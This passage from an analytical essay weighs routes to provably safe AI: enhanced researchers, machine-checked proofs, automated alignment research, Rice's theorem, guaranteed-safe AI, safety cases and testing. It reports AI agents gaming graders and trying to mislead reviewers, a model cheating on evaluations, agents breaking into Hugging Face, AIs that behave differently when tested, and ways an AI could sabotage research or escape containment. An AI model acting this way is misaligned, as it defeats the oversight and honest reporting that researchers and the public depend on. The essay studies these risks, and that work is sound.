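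Selecting embryos is easier than engineering them, but it achieves less. A commenter on Dai's post estimated that choosing the best of six embryos might add 8 to 12 IQ points, even with nearly perfect knowledge of the relevant genes. Each additional embryo adds less than the one before. On a bell curve, the best of six is about 1.3 standard deviations above its siblings' average, the best of 40 about 2.2, and the best of 1,000 only 3.2. *How to Make Superbabies* compares selection to flipping coins and hoping most land on heads. It recommends editing the genes directly, but nobody can yet make many edits reliably in one embryo.

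### Forty years or more

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks the technology needs another 15 to 30 years before people could use it on a large scale. The children would then need about 20 years to grow up and more time to solve anything, so he expects the whole process to take at least 40 to 50 years. Cloning might be quicker, if it worked. *Taking Clones Seriously* was inspired by Yudkowsky's remark that something might go right if there were ten more Paul Christianos. It says that a few decades would be just enough time.

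Suppose the new researchers start work in 45 years and cut the average time for a Friendly AI from 60 years to 10, while its rival gets no faster. In the basic race calculation, where the rival takes 20 years on average, there is only a 5% chance that neither side has finished by then, so the project's chance of finishing first rises from 25% to 27%. If governments had stopped the rival for those 45 years, the new researchers would raise that chance from 65% to 84%. Dai was therefore right to combine his proposal with a delay. If the rival is only four years away on average and nobody stops it, the new researchers make practically no difference.

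Benson-Tilsen lists an early AGI first among the ways his plan could fail. He thinks there is a substantial chance that AGI comes early and a substantial chance that it takes longer, and he still expects the work to have a very high impact. The calculation gives him some support, because bringing the researchers forward from year 45 to year 35 would raise the project's chance of success by another two percentage points, which is a lot if the alternative is human extinction.

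A commenter on Dai's post warned that each successful cloning would come with many miscarriages, early deaths and damaged offspring. Even if cloning were safe, Dai's clones would have no say in the purpose of their lives, and one reader said the plan sounded totalitarian. Another warned that the clones might rebel. If they had an ordinary upbringing instead, they could choose their own careers, and some might choose to build AI.

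Rafe Kennedy, who gave $7,000 to Benson-Tilsen's project, guessed that sufficiently smart people who came of age in time would halve the risk of an existential catastrophe. But he feared that even von Neumann might have worked on making AI more capable, and that someone slightly smarter would not necessarily see the danger. If the new generation speeds up work on AI capabilities sixfold as well as work on safety, the gain from 25% to 27% disappears.

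Millidge objects instead that enhanced people would be harder to make safe than AI. Engineers can copy an AI, stop it, restore an earlier version, control everything it learns from and look for signs of deception in its internal workings, none of which they can do with a person. People have selfish drives and can hide their intentions, and every enhanced person would be different. If a tenth of them turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, society could not decently delete or retrain them, and each experiment in raising better ones would take 20 years.

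This is a strong objection to handing the future to millions of enhanced people, but a few thousand researchers would be much less dangerous. They would think at human speed, could not copy themselves, and would depend on everyone else for food and computers. Kennedy's worry is more serious for a Friendly AI project, because a few very able people on the other side would be enough to bring the deadline forward.

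### Proofs that a machine can check

AI systems do not need 20 years to mature, and they improved very quickly at mathematics in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge that gave people a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level problems. OpenAI tried all ten, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. In May, OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, found while evaluating an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof has already inspired further work in both fields.

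The ten results that OpenAI announced in August each concerned a problem that had been open for at least ten years, and came with proofs that a computer could check. According to the company's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments for the equivalent of about $2,000 in total, humans used the same model to write them up, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

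In Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step. Quartz (2026) reports that the files for the ten August results contained no such gaps.

Machine-checked proofs would greatly help a Friendly AI project because it would not have to trust their author. A proof that passes a working checker is just as good if it comes from a dishonest AI. AI could also save a lot of labour. If an AI had cut the work on the seL4 proof to a tenth, the total for the kernel and its proof would have fallen from about 22 person-years to about four.

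But a checker cannot determine whether the author stated the right theorem. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists and writes the theorem as "the output is always in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept the proof. The programmer forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input.

A theorem that an AI never takes an action it expects to harm anyone has the same weakness. It would be true of an AI that can't predict the effects of its actions, or of one whose definition of harm covers physical injury but not, say, imprisonment. A person has to notice these gaps without help from Lean.

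This was much less of a problem for the August results. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the results were in fields such as high-dimensional geometry, coding theory and group theory. Mathematicians had known the problems for years, so they could compare each formal statement with the problem they knew. Researchers have no agreed statement of friendliness to compare a formal one with.

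### Research with a score, and without one

Safety research also includes experiments, and AI can do these very well when a computer grades the results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only the often mistaken answers of a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

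When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had not applied the method well, but also noted that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the particular data and models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a wider range of problems. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and seeking power, and set five agents to work on each. The agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed methods and tried them on small models, with about half an hour of training per trial. They had up to 48 hours to improve and could read one another's results. They could also see their scores on several tests, but the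 researchers kept one further test hidden.

For all ten behaviours, the method with the best visible score also improved the model on the hidden test. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

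The comparison favours the agents because only they could test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150. A field with few researchers could gain a lot from help this cheap, even if each agent were worse at research than a person.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test of the ten behaviours, close to the released version's 72%. This is a small example of an AI making a more capable one safer. But the experiment covered only behaviours that people already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

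Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody gave it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further money for experiments, and full internet access. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. They gave one paper two points out of six and the other one point, and rejected both.

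The agents understood the questions, did all the engineering without help, and proposed ideas much like the original authors'. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

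Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. But a second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Companies have since released stronger models, so the failure may not last long.

At present, the contrast is discouraging for Friendly AI, because MIRI's work on agent foundations was closer to the task that the agents failed. The work had no score to improve, and researchers had to judge which questions mattered and when an approach had failed. An AI could perhaps have found the proofs in logical induction once someone had defined a logical inductor, but finding that definition was much of the achievement.

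### If AI helps both sides

Rivals can use AI too. Suppose it makes work on Friendly AI *a* times as fast and the rivals' work *b* times as fast. In the basic race, the Friendly AI project then finishes at a rate of *a*/60 per year and its rival at *b*/20, so the chance that the Friendly AI comes first is

(a/60) / (a/60 + b/20) = a / (a + 3b).

| Friendly AI work | Rival work | Chance that Friendly AI comes first |
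|---|---|---|
| No faster | Twice as fast | 14% |
| Twice as fast | Twice as fast | 25% |
| Ten times as fast | Ten times as fast | 25% |
| Three times as fast | Twice as fast | 33% |
| Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | 6% |
| Ten times as fast | Twice as fast | 63% |

Even an enormous speed-up leaves the chance of finishing Friendly AI in time at 25% if rival projects speed up equally. To raise that chance to 50%, AI would have to speed up work on Friendly AI three times as much as work on its rivals.

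The rivals would probably gain more, because their progress is easier to measure and AI is best at improving a measured score. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial was short, but some failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. Other tests would be too dangerous to run, such as giving an AI a real chance to seize power to see whether it would. A company that fears its competitors will also be tempted to put most of its AIs to work on making AI more capable.

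The best argument for the opposite view is that theory needs little computing power. In Cotra's simple model of AI research, nine times as much labour with the same computing power makes progress only three times as fast. Mathematical work on Friendly AI, however, could depend almost entirely on labour. If it became nine times as fast while the rivals' work became three times as fast, the project's chance of finishing first would rise from 25% to 50%.

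This calculation is probably too generous, because researchers may run out of easy ideas and it assumes AI that can do the theory well. But unlike extra people, an AI that thinks faster could also shorten the serial work, because it would get through a chain of insights sooner.

AI might greatly speed up Friendly AI research only shortly before the deadline. Suppose it makes the research 30 times as fast, starting a year before. Researchers could then do 30 years of work in that year, and a project that needs 60 years on average would have a 39% chance of finishing in time. If the speedup came only three months before the deadline, the chance would be 12%. The last few months before the deadline could therefore matter more than many earlier years, but only if companies used their best AIs for safety then.

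### Can anyone trust the help?

An AI good enough to develop a theory of friendliness might already be dangerous, and people would have to rely on its work before they had the theory that was supposed to make such an AI trustworthy. Soares and Fallenstein had this difficulty in mind in 2014, when they chose problems they thought nobody could safely hand over to an early AI.

The agents in Anthropic's experiments already cheated at times. In the study by Wen and colleagues, they could submit answers to an automatic grader as often as they liked. They worked out some correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks. When the researchers tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

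Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from confirmed cheating. This is encouraging, but they could count only the cheating they caught, and they used the same model to confirm cheating as to run the agents, so it may share the agents' blind spots. They also note that their agents made little effort to avoid detection.

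Using many agents may make this worse. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce solutions that are more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research can be dangerous when people are bad at judging the results, because errors then go unnoticed. Suppose a theory of friendliness needs 100 steps that an AI produces and people cannot check, and each step has a 0.5% chance of being deliberately misleading, which is about the rate at which the agents tried to mislead their reviewer. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the steps is misleading is 61%. An AI that wanted the project to fail could sabotage it much more effectively by corrupting a single crucial step.

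Machine-checked proof would remove much of this risk, because people could state the theorems themselves and let an untrusted AI look for the proofs. But they would still need the right theorems. An AI could suggest definitions, but a deceptive or merely careless one could do the most harm there, because the proof checker would accept a flawed definition of friendliness as easily as a good one.

People would therefore have to examine the definitions at human speed. Suppose AI does all the other work instantly and people need 15 years on average to settle the definitions. Against a rival that is four years away on average, the Friendly AI would have a 21% chance of coming first. That is much better than the 6% it would have with a 60-year average, but the rival would still probably win.

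## Would something less than a full proof be enough, and be ready sooner?

A project that cannot finish its proof in time could aim for less. It could prove a few limited properties, or prove nothing and rely on training, testing and monitoring. How much it would give up depends on what a proof can establish about a real machine. A proof can establish only that a mathematical model of the machine has a stated property, provided certain assumptions hold.

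*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay, gives the example of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to establish that the lander's programs would not fail because of flaws in their own design. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If proofs removed all of that risk, the failure rate would fall from 50% to about 40%.

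Proofs about AI have the same limits. Suppose a team proves that an AI never sends a message its filter has rejected. The AI can still do harm if the filter accepts harmful messages or somebody switches the filter off.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some computer scientists have argued that nobody can prove even limited things about a sufficiently powerful AI. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way.

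The theorem follows from Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose somebody has a perfect safety checker and wants to know whether a program Q, which cannot do any harm itself, ever stops. They could write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run Q.
2. When Q stops, do something unsafe.

The new program is unsafe exactly when Q stops, so the safety checker could be used to determine whether Q stops, which is Turing's question. No procedure can do that for every Q, so no perfect safety checker exists.

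Alfonseca, Rahwan and colleagues (2021) concluded that totally containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe an AI that would defeat any supposedly perfect checker. The AI contains a copy of the checker, runs that copy on its own code, and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

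The usual reply is that designers do not need to check every possible program, only their own, which they can write in a way that makes it easier to verify. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Designers can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and reject every design that gets this answer. They would reject some safe designs, but Rice's theorem does not stop them from finding one that passes.

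Alfonseca and colleagues had assumed that a superintelligence might run any possible program in its work. CSER replied that designers could build a superintelligence to run only certain programs. Melo and colleagues suggest starting with a few components that have a proven property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. In their simplest design, a judge program checks each of an AI's outputs, and the system replaces any it rejects with a harmless default answer. If the AI and the judge always finish running, every output the system gives will satisfy the judge, however the AI works internally.

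Somebody still has to write a judge that recognises harm, which brings back much of the problem of value specification. An AI that works in a loop could also do harm through a series of outputs that each look innocent, for example by leaking a secret file one character at a time.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to AIs that rewrite themselves. He argues that no procedure can always determine whether an AI that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only an AI whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such an AI is no longer general.

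This conclusion goes too far, because designers can restrict how the AI changes. If the judge program stays fixed, the AI can rewrite the rest of its code and its outputs will still satisfy the judge. An AI could also accept only changes that come with a proof, as Yudkowsky intended. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, since the AI would have to refuse some safe changes. The restrictions do limit the AI, but it could pass up many improvements and still do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

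### Too large to check, too vague to state

Two practical obstacles are more serious than Rice's theorem. One is the number of possible inputs. An ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so in principle someone could test it on every input. But an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has about 10^301 possible values, far too many to test.

Verification tools avoid this by reasoning about many inputs at once. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library says that even a small modern network, with a few billion numerical settings, is far too large for these tools to handle. He adds that treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would make the mathematics easier, but the conclusions would then be irrelevant to the real network.

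The physicist Max Tegmark is more hopeful. In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he describes what he calls a toy example, a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool turned what the network had learned into ordinary code, and researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen.

Addition is also unusual because people can specify exactly what the right answer is. They cannot do this for good advice or a fair summary, so they would have no theorem to prove about such a task even if the code for it were perfectly readable. The lack of an exact specification is the other obstacle, and faster computers would not remove it.

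### Proving only a few things

A weaker method does not have to be very good to beat a proof that arrives too late. In the race calculation with a rival four years away on average, a Friendly AI that needs 60 years on average has a 6% chance of coming first, while a weaker method that needs four years on average has a 50% chance. The weaker method would be the better choice if it had more than about a 12.5% chance of working, even if the full proof could never fail. In Fox's comparison of 10% with 16%, the break-even point was 25%.

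Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to prove limited properties of AI systems. It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

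Suppose an AI helps to run a power grid. The world model would describe the generators, the lines and the range of possible demand. The specification might require that the chance of a blackout in the next hour stay below one in a million. The AI would propose a plan, and if the verifier could show that the plan met this limit, the grid would follow it, even if nobody understood how the AI had found it. Otherwise a simpler backup controller would take over.

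The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a thousand, this is 90% for 100 steps but less than 0.01% for 10,000. Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up over many changes, and errors in the world model bring back the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time and watching for signs that the model is wrong, which would help if the signs appeared before the damage.

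Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for the dangers that matter most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of deciding whether a new virus would harm people. A precise answer might require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, especially simple cell.

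One commenter called this criticism unfair, because Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed much narrower guarantees, such as proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. That seems far more achievable, since the machine could check each order against a list of known dangers. But an AI much better than people at biology might design a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* complains more generally that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to ask directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write a model when people understand the system well, as they do with a power grid, but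 a model helps much less when nobody knows which assumptions to write down.

The largest test of the approach is *Safeguarded AI*, a British programme that Dalrymple originally led. It has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. The original plan, from 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should use powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

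By May 2026 the plan had changed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Nora Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

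The change supports the argument that proofs come too late. The programme aimed for much less than a Friendly AI, had more money than MIRI spent in 2019–2023, and still had to give up part of its plan because AI was advancing too quickly.

The remaining work could be useful within a year or two, though. The deadline depends partly on how well people guard their computers, and verified software is harder to break into. The seL4 kernel withstood tests by expert attackers in real systems, including a manned helicopter. An AI that could not escape from its own computer or enter other people's would find it harder to take control, so the deadline might come later.

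A superhuman AI could look for whatever the proof leaves out. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, and an AI could persuade an operator to let it out. Ammann is also unsure how much AI can help the programme. One of her open questions is whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Making ordinary AI safe

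Paul Christiano proposed working on the safety of the AI that people were already building, instead of waiting for a different kind. He thought AGI might come from larger versions of existing machine-learning systems, without any deep new insight into intelligence. If so, researchers could start learning how to align such systems straight away. The goal was an AI that tries to do what its operators want and lets them correct it, even if nobody can prove that it will.

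Christiano helped develop a method that AI companies now use widely. People compare pairs of answers from an AI, and a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the AI to give answers that this network scores highly. The method works less well when people cannot tell which answer is better, which will often happen once an AI knows more than they do.

Christiano proposed letting AI help people judge AI. A person divides a hard question into parts, gives the parts to AI assistants and combines their answers. Developers then train a new AI to produce the combined answer directly, and it becomes the assistant for the next round. If each question has ten parts, an answer after three rounds can draw on 1,000 small pieces of reasoning, each simple enough for a person to follow. Christiano hoped the AI would become much more capable while remaining about as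 trustworthy as the people who trained it.

This could fail if a question does not divide neatly, or if a deception is visible only in the whole answer. Small errors could also accumulate from one round to the next. Even if the method worked perfectly, the AI would inherit the judgement of the people at the start, including their mistakes.

The great advantage of Christiano's approach is speed. Researchers who follow it use the same kinds of systems as their rivals, so they don't have to invent another kind of AI before making it safe. A safe version might need only some extra training and testing, so it might be ready months after an unsafe one, or even at the same time.

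Yudkowsky thought this put the work in the wrong order. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he accepted that a Friendly AI could contain parts nobody fully understood, such as a learned vision system, but he thought its designers had to decide first where such parts were safe to use. He was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a large AI already built from many such parts.

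Jacob Steinhardt said that the more technical safety work researchers do, the later in development they can add safety to an AI. Building safety in from the beginning takes the least technical work but much more outreach, presumably because the builders have to agree early. Few of the leading AI companies waited for MIRI's theory, so research on adding safety late has become more valuable than it looked in 2013.

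The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour they worked on, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, although its developer had presumably trained it to be helpful and honest. The Anthropic result concerned failures that researchers had already described and could measure, whereas the most dangerous failures at superhuman ability may be ones nobody has thought to measure.

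*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives a general reason for concern: training optimises an imperfect substitute for what people want. For example, answers that people approve of are usually good, but a more capable AI can find more ways to win approval with bad ones.

### Safety cases

A company that used any of these methods might still have to convince others that the result is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and in September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring them before frontier training runs continue.

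Asking for the argument during training makes sense because an AI can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tightened limits on network access and permissions across its research systems.

A safety case for an AI can make three main claims: that the AI is too weak to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. Tests can support the first claim fairly well today, at least for some dangers. For a superhuman AI, the first claim is false and the second is doubtful, so the safety case depends almost entirely on showing that the AI would not try. This is close to what a Friendly AI was supposed to guarantee.

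Several safeguards together can be much stronger than one. If an AI has a 10% chance of getting past each of two safeguards, and the chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of getting past both. In the discussion under Fox and Sotala's essay, one participant defended imperfect layers of security for this reason. Another expected a superhuman AI to find a single weakness that would get it past every layer. If every method of getting past the first safeguard also worked on the second, the risk would stay at 10%.

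Some safeguards have serious weaknesses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 study of programs that try to detect hidden instructions in the material an AI agent reads. The programs did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the context.

Yudkowsky saw some value in alarms that show when an AI is starting to go wrong, because an alarm might reveal that the whole approach is unsafe while a team still has time to abandon it. But he feared that teams would instead fix the particular fault and declare the AI safe again.

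OpenAI faced this choice when it paused its largest training run after the break-in. It strengthened its safeguards and then restarted the run. Restarting was reasonable if the problem was weak security around the model, but dangerous if the model's behaviour was a sign that this kind of training produces AIs that will break out whenever they can. A good safety case would need evidence showing which explanation was right.

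A company can write a safety case in weeks or months, so almost any project could have one before the deadline, but a convincing case may take far longer. If reviewers accept weak arguments, requiring a safety case adds little safety. If they are strict and nobody can explain why a superhuman AI would be safe, training has to stop until somebody can, much as if proof were required. Rivals without strict reviewers would then have the advantage.

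### Do tests on weaker AIs carry over?

Christiano's approach and most safety cases depend on tests of AIs that people can still control. If an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time, but only in situations like those tested.

In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that he trusted statistical guarantees for exactly what they cover. If someone takes 1,000 samples from a well-mixed barrel and finds no fault, the next sample will probably be fine. He objected that 10,000 simulations and the real-world attempt that follows them are not samples from the same barrel. A superintelligence would also face conditions that nobody could have varied in earlier tests. For example, it might for the first time be able to copy itself beyond anyone's reach.

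The problem is worse if the AI knows people are testing it, because an AI with bad goals could behave well until it was too strong to stop. More tests of the same kind would not solve this. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that tests cannot easily rule out an AI that recognises a test and acts differently elsewhere.

Steinhardt thought that Yudkowsky underestimated how robust a working system has to be. He argued that no small part of the brain makes decisions alone, and that a brain keeps working after one part is damaged. He did not expect a system that had made good decisions 10,000 times to suddenly make a terrible one. Yudkowsky answered that brains are robust mainly to the kinds of change that people's ancestors faced, and cope less well with new things such as high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt replied that people "don't go that haywire".

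Both sides of this exchange may be partly right, because good behaviour can carry over to somewhat new conditions and still fail in very new ones. The size of each advance in AI therefore matters a great deal. If AI improves gradually, as Goertzel expected, each model differs only slightly from the last, and people can find what has gone wrong, correct it and test again before the next advance.

Suppose there are ten steps between today's AI and a superintelligence, and each has a 20% chance of producing a new and dangerous failure. In a hard takeoff, nobody has time to correct anything, and the chance of getting through all ten steps is

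0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

If progress is slow enough for people to catch and correct 95% of failures, the risk at each step falls to 1%, and the chance of getting through all the steps rises to 90%. If they catch only half, the chance is 35%. A slow takeoff therefore helps a great deal only if failures remain visible as AI becomes more capable.

People have noticed many failures so far, including the ones that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But nobody can calculate from these examples what share of failures people catch, because the examples don't include the ones people missed. Two independent evaluators could estimate how many failures remain by comparing the ones they find, as the two proofreaders did with errors in a book. If the AI deliberately hid a failure from both evaluators, though, their estimate would be too low.
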